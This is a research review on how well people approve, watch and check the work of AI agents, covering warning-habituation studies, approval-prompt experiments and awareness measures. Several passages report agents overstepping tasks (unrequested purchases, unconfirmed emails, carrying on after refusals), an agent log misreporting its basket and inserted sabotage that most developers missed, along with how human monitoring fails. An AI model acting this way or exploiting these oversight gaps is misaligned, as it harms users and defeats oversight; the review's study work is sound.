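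## Experiments on approving and watching an agent while it works

Researchers can test whether people notice a harmful request by planting one and seeing who refuses it. They ran similar tests on computer security warnings long before people supervised AI agents.

### Security warnings before agents

This older research dates from 2006 to 2018 and concerns browsers and phones whose warnings have mostly changed since.

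In 2011, an Android phone listed what a new app would be able to do, such as send text messages, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 users and watched 25 more install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the list existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when a permission had made them cancel an installation.

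Browser warnings were more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Chrome and Firefox on more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users continued past 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's. When the warning was that a site had failed an identity check, they continued past 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. So people can heed warnings, at least when the warnings fill the screen, appear rarely and are nearly always right, as the malware warnings were. An agent's approval prompts, by contrast, appear often and nearly always concern something harmless.

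Chrome's identity warnings were closer to that situation, because many were false alarms. Users continued past the most common type 82% of the time, compared with 57% for warnings about expired certificates, and they decided faster on the common type. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, although users may have had good reason to think the common error harmless.

Akhawe and Felt also found little sign that extra clicks deterred people. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. Getting past an identity warning in Firefox took three steps, and 84% of the users who completed the first two also completed the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click through the remaining steps. If so, a second "Are you sure?" on an agent's payment request wouldn't help much. A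 link to further details wouldn't help much either, since Chrome's users opened one on only 1.6% of identity warnings.

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, can begin very early. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues then scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Attention to the warnings fell within each session and over the week, and only partly recovered overnight.

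The same researchers ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who installed apps on their own phones from an app store built by the researchers. The students were told to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and that they might lose course credit if they ignored this instruction. A quiz confirmed that they knew the four permissions. The students saw only about five permission warnings a day, but among those whose warnings always looked the same, the rejection rate for risky apps fell from 87% to 55%.

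For the other students, the warning changed its appearance each time, with new colours, symbols or animations. Their rejection rate fell more slowly, from 87% to 76%. The experiment ended after three weeks, so it can't show whether people eventually learn to ignore changing warnings too.

A redesign can also change people's behavior without improving their understanding. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote Chrome's identity warning to help users understand it or, failing that, choose the safe option. Nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, but the researchers concluded that they had failed to produce a warning people understood.

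### The 1,053-tester experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment so far on approval prompts for an agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

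The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed.

These figures imply that 137 commands were stopped by both the tester and the check, and 110 by neither. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, so human review added almost nothing as a backup here. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught and 5% of those it missed, which suggests that commands that got past the software were also harder for people to recognize.

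Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the habituation research, but habituation can't explain why 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command near the start. The students in the app experiment rejected 87% of risky apps at first. They had a short, plain-language list of things to refuse, while the testers had to recognize a dangerous command without being told to look for one. Vance and colleagues mention a closer precedent from 2013, in which online workers clicked through the same dialog box repeatedly before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

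The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that rate may not hold in real use, for several reasons. The most important is that the files weren't theirs and a careless approval wouldn't hurt them, so they probably refused less often than developers do on their own projects. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. In one that Akhawe and Felt describe, over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue past a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In two such studies, between 55% and 80% of people continued past Firefox's identity warning, compared with 33% in ordinary browsing. If working on real projects raised refusals of dangerous commands by the same factor, developers would refuse between 20% and 46% of them. This adjustment is crude, partly because Firefox had changed the warning's wording in the meantime, but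 even at the top of the range developers would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Other features of the experiment probably made refusals more common than they would be in practice. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many dangerous commands in real use look like routine installations. A command swapped in from outside should also look out of place in the tester's task. And every tester saw a dangerous command within a single session, while a real user might go months without seeing one.

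Two other factors could bias the result in either direction. Knowing about the evaluation might have made testers more careful, or led them to assume that nothing on the screen could do harm. Anthropic doesn't say how well the testers could read commands. If they were worse at it than most developers, the result understates what developers would catch.

Anthropic's commercial interest matters here too, because low human scores supported its decision to make the automated check the default. The comparison also lacks a figure for how often the check blocked harmless commands. Without it, the 89% is hard to judge, since a check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands.

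Most of these objections apply less to the fall from 17% to 5%, since testers had as little to lose early in a session as late. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said that it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before they saw the dangerous one may have been those who clicked fastest. The cause of the fall is also unclear. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information, and an hour of paid testing could produce all three.

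Anthropic looked at real sessions, where people had more at stake. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. Still, people approving actions manually didn't stop every harmful one, even with real stakes.

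### Email, purchases and bookings

Most people who use a consumer agent will get requests in ordinary language about their own messages and money, not shell commands. These requests should be easier to judge. Two experiments from 2026 tested this with simulated everyday tasks.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed results from 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went further, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including any amount or recipient.

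One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task. A second group saw only the requests that an automated reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven of the excessive ones, and approved 46% of those seven. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive requests that those rules sent to them.

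These approvals don't look reflexive, since people who decided on every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or nearly eight seconds each. Approval also didn't rise with the number of prompts. The group that wrote its own rules saw only about 11 prompts on average but had a higher approval rate, and Yan can't say why. The two groups' rates aren't fully comparable, because a "never" rule removed some requests before anyone saw them, and Yan assigned some of the later participants only to the rule-writing group. But the overall difference in how much excess each design blocked was similar among participants who joined before the change in assignment.

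Approving these requests was also not clearly a mistake. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it, and a user can widen the scope of a task when the agent asks. People were also somewhat selective, as only 21% of the group that decided on everything let the agent post publicly that they were travelling.

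Yan's better evidence of a problem comes from comparing participants' decisions with their own earlier preferences. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an agent to handle various actions. In the rule-writing group, 56 of the excessive requests that reached a participant were for actions that the same person had said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds on seeing a concrete case, but they weren't reliably enforcing the limits they had set. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported a high sense of control.

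The other experiment varied what the prompt displayed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies full invoice records into a file with an innocent name, then asks to send the file to the auditor. Because the recipient is also correct, nothing in the request reveals the problem.

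Eighty volunteers each received 12 requests in tasks involving email and calendars, documents, and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, some visibly and others only in combination with earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four designs.

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
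|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 seconds |

People using the ordinary prompt approved more than half of the harmful requests, even though approving and refusing requests was all they had to do in the session. The prompt's short description left out facts they needed, so much of this can't be due to inattention. Adding information produced the largest improvement but more than doubled the time per decision. The final step was to rearrange the same facts around their consequence. This may have helped further, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. When a violation depended on how several steps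 were connected, the group with the log and the group with the consequence statement each approved seven of 30 harmful requests.

These volunteers were probably more alert than real users would be, because they soon learned that harmful requests were common and they had no other work to attend to. They also had only 12 requests to review, and someone whose agent sends 40 a day is much less likely to spend 33 seconds on each, as they did.

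Across the three experiments, people approved 86% of dangerous requests when there was one in a session, 40% to 67% when seven of 18 actions went too far, and 24% to 55% when half were harmful. This pattern would fit with people looking less carefully when problems are rarer, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and definitions of harm. If rarity is the main reason, people could miss a larger share of problems in everyday use than in any of these experiments.

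Agents may also lower people's guard in a way that browser warnings don't. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of attackers who deceive users through a compromised agent, argues that users who delegate a task shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" A browser warning concerns a stranger's website, whereas an approval prompt comes from an agent the user asked for help, and refusing it delays the user's own task.

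### Watching an agent use a screen

Some agents operate websites as a person would, by clicking and typing, and let the user watch. In principle, a user who watches can catch problems that don't appear in any prompt.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on 16 shopping, social media and video sites they had built. Each site had a different manipulative design, known as a dark pattern, such as a box ticked in advance or a confusingly worded consent question. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

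In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator working, shown beside a text version of its plan. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task.

Participants generally did better when supervising an agent than when working alone. They avoided the manipulation more often for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. (Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, but in four of these the avoidance rate was 100% in both conditions.) For example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80% with pre-ticked boxes and from 46% to 82% with trick questions. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so the percentages for individual designs are rough.

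Part of this benefit came from Operator's well-timed requests for confirmation rather than from participants watching it. In the researchers' earlier test without a supervisor, Operator stopped to ask for confirmation on five of the 16 sites, including the ones with pre-ticked boxes and trick questions. Four of the ten improvements were on those five sites. Participants nearly always examined the agent's work when it asked, and otherwise tended to accept its choices.

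Participants also avoided manipulation without noticing it. Many stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Users who want the item may be slower to stop, since participants had no real purchase to lose.

Participants seemed to see less of the page when they supervised the agent. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative after 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Each condition had 176 tasks, so the difference is about 12 answers and could easily be chance. The interviews are more persuasive. Four participants said they looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and two others looked only at the tab it had open, missing the alternatives elsewhere. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's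 choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and decided they would have picked a different one.

Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling, a narrowing of attention to the agent's chosen path. It differs from habituation because it can affect even a person who watches every click closely. In the house move, a user might watch the agent compare removal firms and accept a quote for £640, and remember the figure afterwards. But if the agent never scrolled down to a firm charging £500, she didn't see that firm either, so she can't judge whether the agent made a good choice.

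The display added to the difficulty. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the live page, and often missing actions because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen said they had to infer why the agent had chosen something. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product and asked the interviewer whether that was correct. Guessing the agent's reasons leaves users with less effort for inspecting the page.

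The use of a recording limits what the experiment can show about real supervision. Every participant saw the same agent behaviour, but they couldn't take over and fix a choice, as they could with a live agent. Their task was also to watch the agent, which people don't always do outside an experiment. In the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another gave the agent its instructions and came back when it had finished. People watch even less when a consumer agent keeps running after they close the app.

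### What people remember of it

All of these experiments measure what people do or notice while the agent is working. A user who approves a deposit also needs to know a week later that she has paid it, and there is very little evidence on whether users still know such things later.

The closest evidence comes from browser research. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2006 study in which 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a security warning without reading it. Only one of the 22 could later tell the researchers what it had said. People may treat an agent's prompts the same way. But a technical warning gets in the way of reaching a website, whereas a request to spend £640 on a user's own house move concerns something she cares about, and she may remember it much better.

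The agent experiments don't establish whether users lose track of what an agent has done. Anthropic reports only whether testers approved the dangerous command, so its results don't distinguish a tester who read the command, misjudged it and remembered it from one who never looked. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the ordinary prompt got 57% of the comprehension questions right, but the session lasted only about 20 minutes. Tang and colleagues interviewed people immediately after each task, so neither study shows what people remember later.

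Yan's experiment came closest to the situation of a real user, who makes a series of small decisions during the day and has to deal with the results. At the end, participants saw a list of everything the agent had done. Asking them to write their own list first would have taken another minute or two and shown how much people know about a day's worth of actions they had just approved.

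## Measuring what users know, and how well they check finished work

To measure what a user knows about her agent's work, researchers have to ask her factual questions and check her answers against a record of what happened. Researchers have done this with pilots, drivers and surgeons for decades. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 systematic reviews, which together include at least 477 studies, and identifies 38 measurement tools. Three of these (SAGAT, SPAM and SART) illustrate most of the choices a researcher has to make.

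### SAGAT, SPAM and SART

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a quiz that Endsley developed for simulators. The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hides the displays, and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The researcher marks the answers against those of an expert who knows the full situation. Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per session, each with about 10 to 15 questions and lasting no more than two minutes.

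SAGAT measures what people have in their heads, and it has the best evidence behind it. Of the 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5%. Among the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly, the figure was 94%. These percentages assume that the expected differences existed. Moens and colleagues also flag as a possible concern that the evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews. SAGAT requires new questions for every task, and the questions may draw people's attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. Because the displays are hidden, operators get no credit for knowing exactly where to look.

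In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on, so people get credit for knowing where to find an answer. The researcher asks one question at a time while the work continues, and records both the answer and the response time. Someone who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond quickly, but a slow response can also mean that the person was busy. Operators may postpone a question until they are ready, so researchers tend to sample the calmer moments. SPAM detected only 64% of expected differences, and in six of 15 studies the questions harmed performance or added to the workload.

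SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is much easier to use because people simply rate themselves afterwards. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out the method, in which ten ratings combine into one score:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how unstable, complex and variable the situation seemed. Supply is how much alertness and concentration the person had available. Understanding covers the information they had and how familiar they were with the situation.

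People can't report what they don't know they missed. Most of the studies Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART and the quiz-based measures. SART scores do correlate with confidence, and people who did well at a task may rate their awareness higher for that reason alone. In *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), an augmented-reality study of 30 people, the correlation between SART and an objective assessment of awareness was 0.26, so one accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the other. SART's formula also suits background agents badly, because someone who ignores her agent could honestly report that it demanded very little of her, which raises her score.

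Even so, researchers who study agents often rely on ratings. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard for supervising several coding agents at once. Their 16 participants completed tickets 63% faster with it and reported better awareness of what the agents were doing. The study measured speed from logs but awareness from ratings on a seven-point scale, so the participants may have known more or may only have felt better informed. Good task performance wouldn't show which, because a user whose agent does everything well can succeed while knowing nothing about what it did. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

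### Questions for an agent that works for days

The agent handling the house move works mostly while its user is doing something else, so researchers have no simulation to freeze. They can still question her during the week. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* used this approach with military staff during a training exercise. Twice a day, a SAGAT questionnaire appeared on each person's screen, and the exercise resumed when they had answered.

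A study of a consumer agent could work similarly. At a random time each day, the study's software would lock the user's agent app and email for two minutes and ask her a few questions at each of Endsley's three levels. *Training Human-Robot Teams Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) offers a compact model, in which people supervising robot vehicles answered one question per level about each vehicle, five times in every trial. For the house move, the questions might be:

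| Level | Question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Which contracts has it made or ended since Monday? | The activity log, checked against the companies' confirmations |
| What that commits her to | On what date does her broadband end, and what will she pay? | The broadband company's confirmation and terms |
| What it will do next | If the removal firm proposes another date, will the agent accept it, refuse it or ask her? | Her permission settings, and repeated trials on a copy of the agent |

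*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* repeats Endsley's advice to ask only questions that matter to the person's task and whose answers are easy to mark right or wrong. Answers to third-level questions are the hardest to mark, because the same agent may accept the new date on one occasion and ask about it on another.

Researchers can't check a user's answers against the agent's summary, because the summary may have misled the user. They shouldn't rely on the log alone either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant whose agent was ordering food online. The log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

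It would help to let users answer "I don't know" and to count those answers separately from wrong ones. A user who is unsure when the broadband ends can look it up, but one who wrongly believes it runs until the 28th has no reason to check.

A user who scores poorly with the app locked may still know where to find the answers, so a poor score isn't necessarily a failure. The researchers could then unlock the app, repeat the questions and time her, as in SPAM. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested this kind of lookup with eight people, who answered questions about an agent's recorded work with the record open. They got 93% right with a new display, at about 90 seconds a question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with an ordinary dashboard. A user who scores badly from memory but well with the record open mainly needs a reason to open it. If she scores badly both times, the record itself needs to be improved.

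Questioning people also changes what they know. A user who is asked on Tuesday whether her agent has ended any contracts will probably check on Wednesday. To measure this effect, researchers could question a comparison group only at the end of the week.

### Why the list needs false items

Another option is a recognition test, in which the user goes through a list of actions and says which ones her agent took. It is quicker to mark than open questions, and it picks up things she knows but wouldn't have thought to mention. But if the agent took every action on the list, a user who remembers nothing can get full marks by saying yes to all of them.

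Suppose the list contains ten real actions and ten made-up ones. The user recognizes six of the real actions and accepts three of the false ones, so her hit rate is 0.6 and her false-alarm rate is 0.3. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), converts each rate into a z-score, its position on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first:

d′ = z(0.6) − z(0.3) ≈ 0.253 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.78

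A d′ of zero means she can't tell real actions from invented ones. With a d′ of 0.78, she would pick the real action from a pair about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Her six hits mean little without the number of false alarms. Another user might also recognize six real actions but accept six false ones. He would be accepting 60% of the items whether they were real or false, so his d′ would be zero. A third user with six hits and one false alarm would have a d′ of about 1.53. A test without false items would give all three the same score.

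However, twenty items are too few to grade one person. A rough 95% interval around her score runs from −0.4 to 1.9, which includes the score expected from guessing. Researchers would need longer lists or, more realistically, many users.

The false items also have to be plausible, such as "cancelled the electricity account", because an item like "bought a boat" would only test common sense. Logs of other people's agents doing similar tasks would be a good source. Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants which actions were invented, or some will leave believing that their electricity is about to be cut off. They should also report the important actions separately, since d′ gives cancelling the broadband the same weight as turning down a removal firm.

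### The nearest studies so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested what users know about an agent's past actions in their own accounts. The closest studies tested memory of work done with a chatbot, or knowledge of code that an agent wrote.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports a recognition test that included false items, though participants used a chatbot rather than an agent. Each of the 184 participants came up with 40 ideas for solving problems such as plastic in the oceans, and wrote a sentence about each idea. The chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. They recognized 86.9% of the original sentences and wrongly accepted 26.6% of the new ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.75. They accepted 39.2% of the new sentences about problems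 they had worked on, even though the researchers had made those sentences distinctive.

Memory was also worse when the chatbot had done more. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people recognized about 98% of the solutions they had produced alone and 88% of those where the chatbot helped with both steps. These participants were present while the chatbot helped, asking for text and copying it into place. A user whose agent acts while she is asleep will probably remember less, unless the action matters much more to her than the solutions did to the participants.

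In the closest study of agents, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a web game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then took a surprise quiz on their code, which was hidden except for snippets shown in some questions. They had to pick out parts of it from made-up alternatives and explain what other parts did. The agent users had built a more accurate game in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the quiz.

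Balepur and colleagues also checked whether people could spot the false answers without seeing the code. Two students who hadn't seen it got 38% right on questions where guessing would give 50%. Still, the quiz covered the finished code rather than the agent's actions, and it came immediately after the task.

Other studies had the elements needed to measure what users know but addressed different questions. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants watched an agent's work, judged whether it had succeeded and rated their own understanding. Yan ended with a list of actions that included no false items and asked participants only whether they were fine with each action, so their answers measured acceptance rather than knowledge.

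Some observations suggest that a direct test would find large gaps in what users know. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes participants who watched an agent attentively and still lost track of whether it was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. One gave an incorrect account of what it had done. In *Morae* (2025), blind and low-vision users were unaware in 95% of cases that the agent had several valid options. That figure may not apply to sighted users.

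### Checking work that looks finished

Even a user who knows what her agent did may not be able to tell whether the work is correct. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on this. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it or ask questions about it. Their code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

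The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it was visibly broken, failing the checks and including a comment that explained why. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have come to zero.

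The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight was how confident participants were in the result and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it. Behavioral oversight was what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight was whether they fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They had rarely accepted the code without any checks of their own:

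| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks. This would look like careful supervision in a usage log, but many of them had only rerun the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. One said they had run the tests and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In the house move, the equivalent would be opening the broadband company's email and seeing that it is a genuine confirmation, but not comparing its date with the end of the tenancy.

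Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. Participants then saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from realizing that the tasks contained traps. Users of consumer agents don't normally get this kind of feedback partway through their work.

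Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so people may not get better at checking just by delegating more. Python skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Visible failures may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from just six people and is suspiciously low. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if alertness had simply worn off, detection should have fallen to roughly that level. The difference between the 50% and 9% rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call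 it suggestive, which seems right.

### Confidence, time and other substitutes

Quizzes and planted defects take a lot of work, and time on task was the most promising easier measure in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. On the tasks they got right, they also spent more of their time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. But participants who found a defect then had to repair it and test the repair, so some of the extra time may be a result of catching the defect rather than a reason for it. With a consumer agent, the software may also be unable to distinguish a user who is reading from one who has put her phone down.

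Eye movements and heart rate were less useful. People's eyes moved differently in successful and failed tasks when the researchers pooled everyone's results, but the pattern disappeared or reversed when they compared the same person's successes and failures. No heart or breathing measure reliably separated hits from misses.

Self-ratings of thoroughness were a better sign than confidence of whether someone had caught a defect, at least when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught it. Ratings from different people weren't comparable in this way. A researcher could therefore learn more from a user saying she checked less carefully than usual than from her saying she is a careful person.

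Users' confidence also didn't match their accuracy in a study of a web-browsing agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display to help users check the agent's answers and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. If the researchers had measured only speed and confidence, the design would have looked like a clear success.

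The students in the web-game study are a partial exception, in that those who used the agent recognized that they understood their code less well. This may be because they were judging their own understanding, and people can notice when they don't follow how something works, but they have no sign of a silent defect. If so, a user's report that she doesn't know what her agent has been doing deserves more weight than her report that everything is fine.

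None of these detection rates should be used as an estimate for everyday errands. Participants in the silent-defect experiment were aged 19 to 35 and worked on short functions with written requirements. They caught between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so a different set of six tasks could have produced a very different average. Long and colleagues cite another experiment, with over 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted. A user checking an agent's arrangements for her house move knows what she wanted, but she can't test a removal firm the way a developer tests code. Researchers could use the same design to measure how well users check errands. They could give people a week of an agent's finished errands, plant a wrong date or an extra charge in some whose summaries look fine, and count how many of these errors people find.

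## Surveys and interviews on what users expect an agent to do

A user who checks her agent's finished work looks for mistakes in the things she expected it to do. In the house move, she might check the removal firm, the date and the price, but not the broadband, because it never occurred to her that the agent would deal with it. Researchers have studied these expectations by questioning students, programmers, forum users and people who build AI companions. Nearly all of this evidence is people's own accounts, which are a better guide to what users expect and object to than to how often agents surprise them.

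### The task and the agent's reach

Users often think of an agent in terms of the task they have just given it. But what the agent can reach depends on which accounts they have connected, which permissions they have left in place and what it remembers about them. For instance, an agent looking for a removal firm may accept the cheapest quote because it remembers that the user wanted the cheapest option for a holiday.

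Two software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had mistakenly assumed that the permissions they gave an agent covered only the task they assigned. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The other gave an agent full permission and found that it sometimes created extra files. Neither agent exceeded its permissions.

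Users also tend to give an agent more access over time. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to classify 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. They then read 240 excerpts closely. Users who wrote about the agent's independence kept giving it more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Users who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted, usually when they installed the agent, rather than harm they had suffered. Another user discovered that the agent had been running 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled, and that each check cost them money.

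Users have even more trouble keeping track of an agent's memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites research in which most chatbot users wrongly assumed that sensitive details stayed within one conversation. It also cites audits suggesting that chatbots save most memories in the background, without users knowing at the time. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, notes that controls for viewing and deleting memories don't help much if the agent stores more than users can see.

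Telling an agent to "forget that" may not do what the user expects. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code of 12 open-source agent projects without running them. Two kept outdated facts alongside the current ones, and another marked a record as deleted but erased it only after a retention period. One assistant could also revise its profile of the user while she was away, so she might notice that its replies had changed without knowing why.

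Users can also misjudge what a refusal does. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. Codex stopped asking but carried on working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The software had recorded refusals of particular actions, but the user may have meant to reject the whole approach. Similarly, someone who refuses to let her agent pay a removal firm's deposit may not want to commit to any firm yet, but the agent might then book one that doesn't ask for a deposit.

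### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use the term "delegation regret" for regret that an agent took an action the user wouldn't have authorized, even though the agent performed it well. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. None of the students had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent before. After each task, the students rated the agent on several five-point scales.

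| Task | Stakes, as classed by the researchers | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as a final assignment | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

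OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. At the end of the session, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews before actions, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts.

The students had arguably authorized an email to the professor, but not that particular email, because they hadn't seen the text. Their task was to have the agent write and send one, and one student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it but still expected a chance to review it first. A user who tells her agent to book the cheapest removal firm might likewise expect to see the terms before the agent accepts them.

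The schedule task is a clearer example of an agent doing something nobody requested. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder, and one complained that it hadn't mentioned doing so. The file was harmless, but the agent had acted in the user's account without the user's knowledge.

Students also rated the agent least successful on the email, so some of the lost trust may come from disappointment with what it wrote. Disappointment explains less convincingly why their wish to be asked was far stronger for the email than for any other task.

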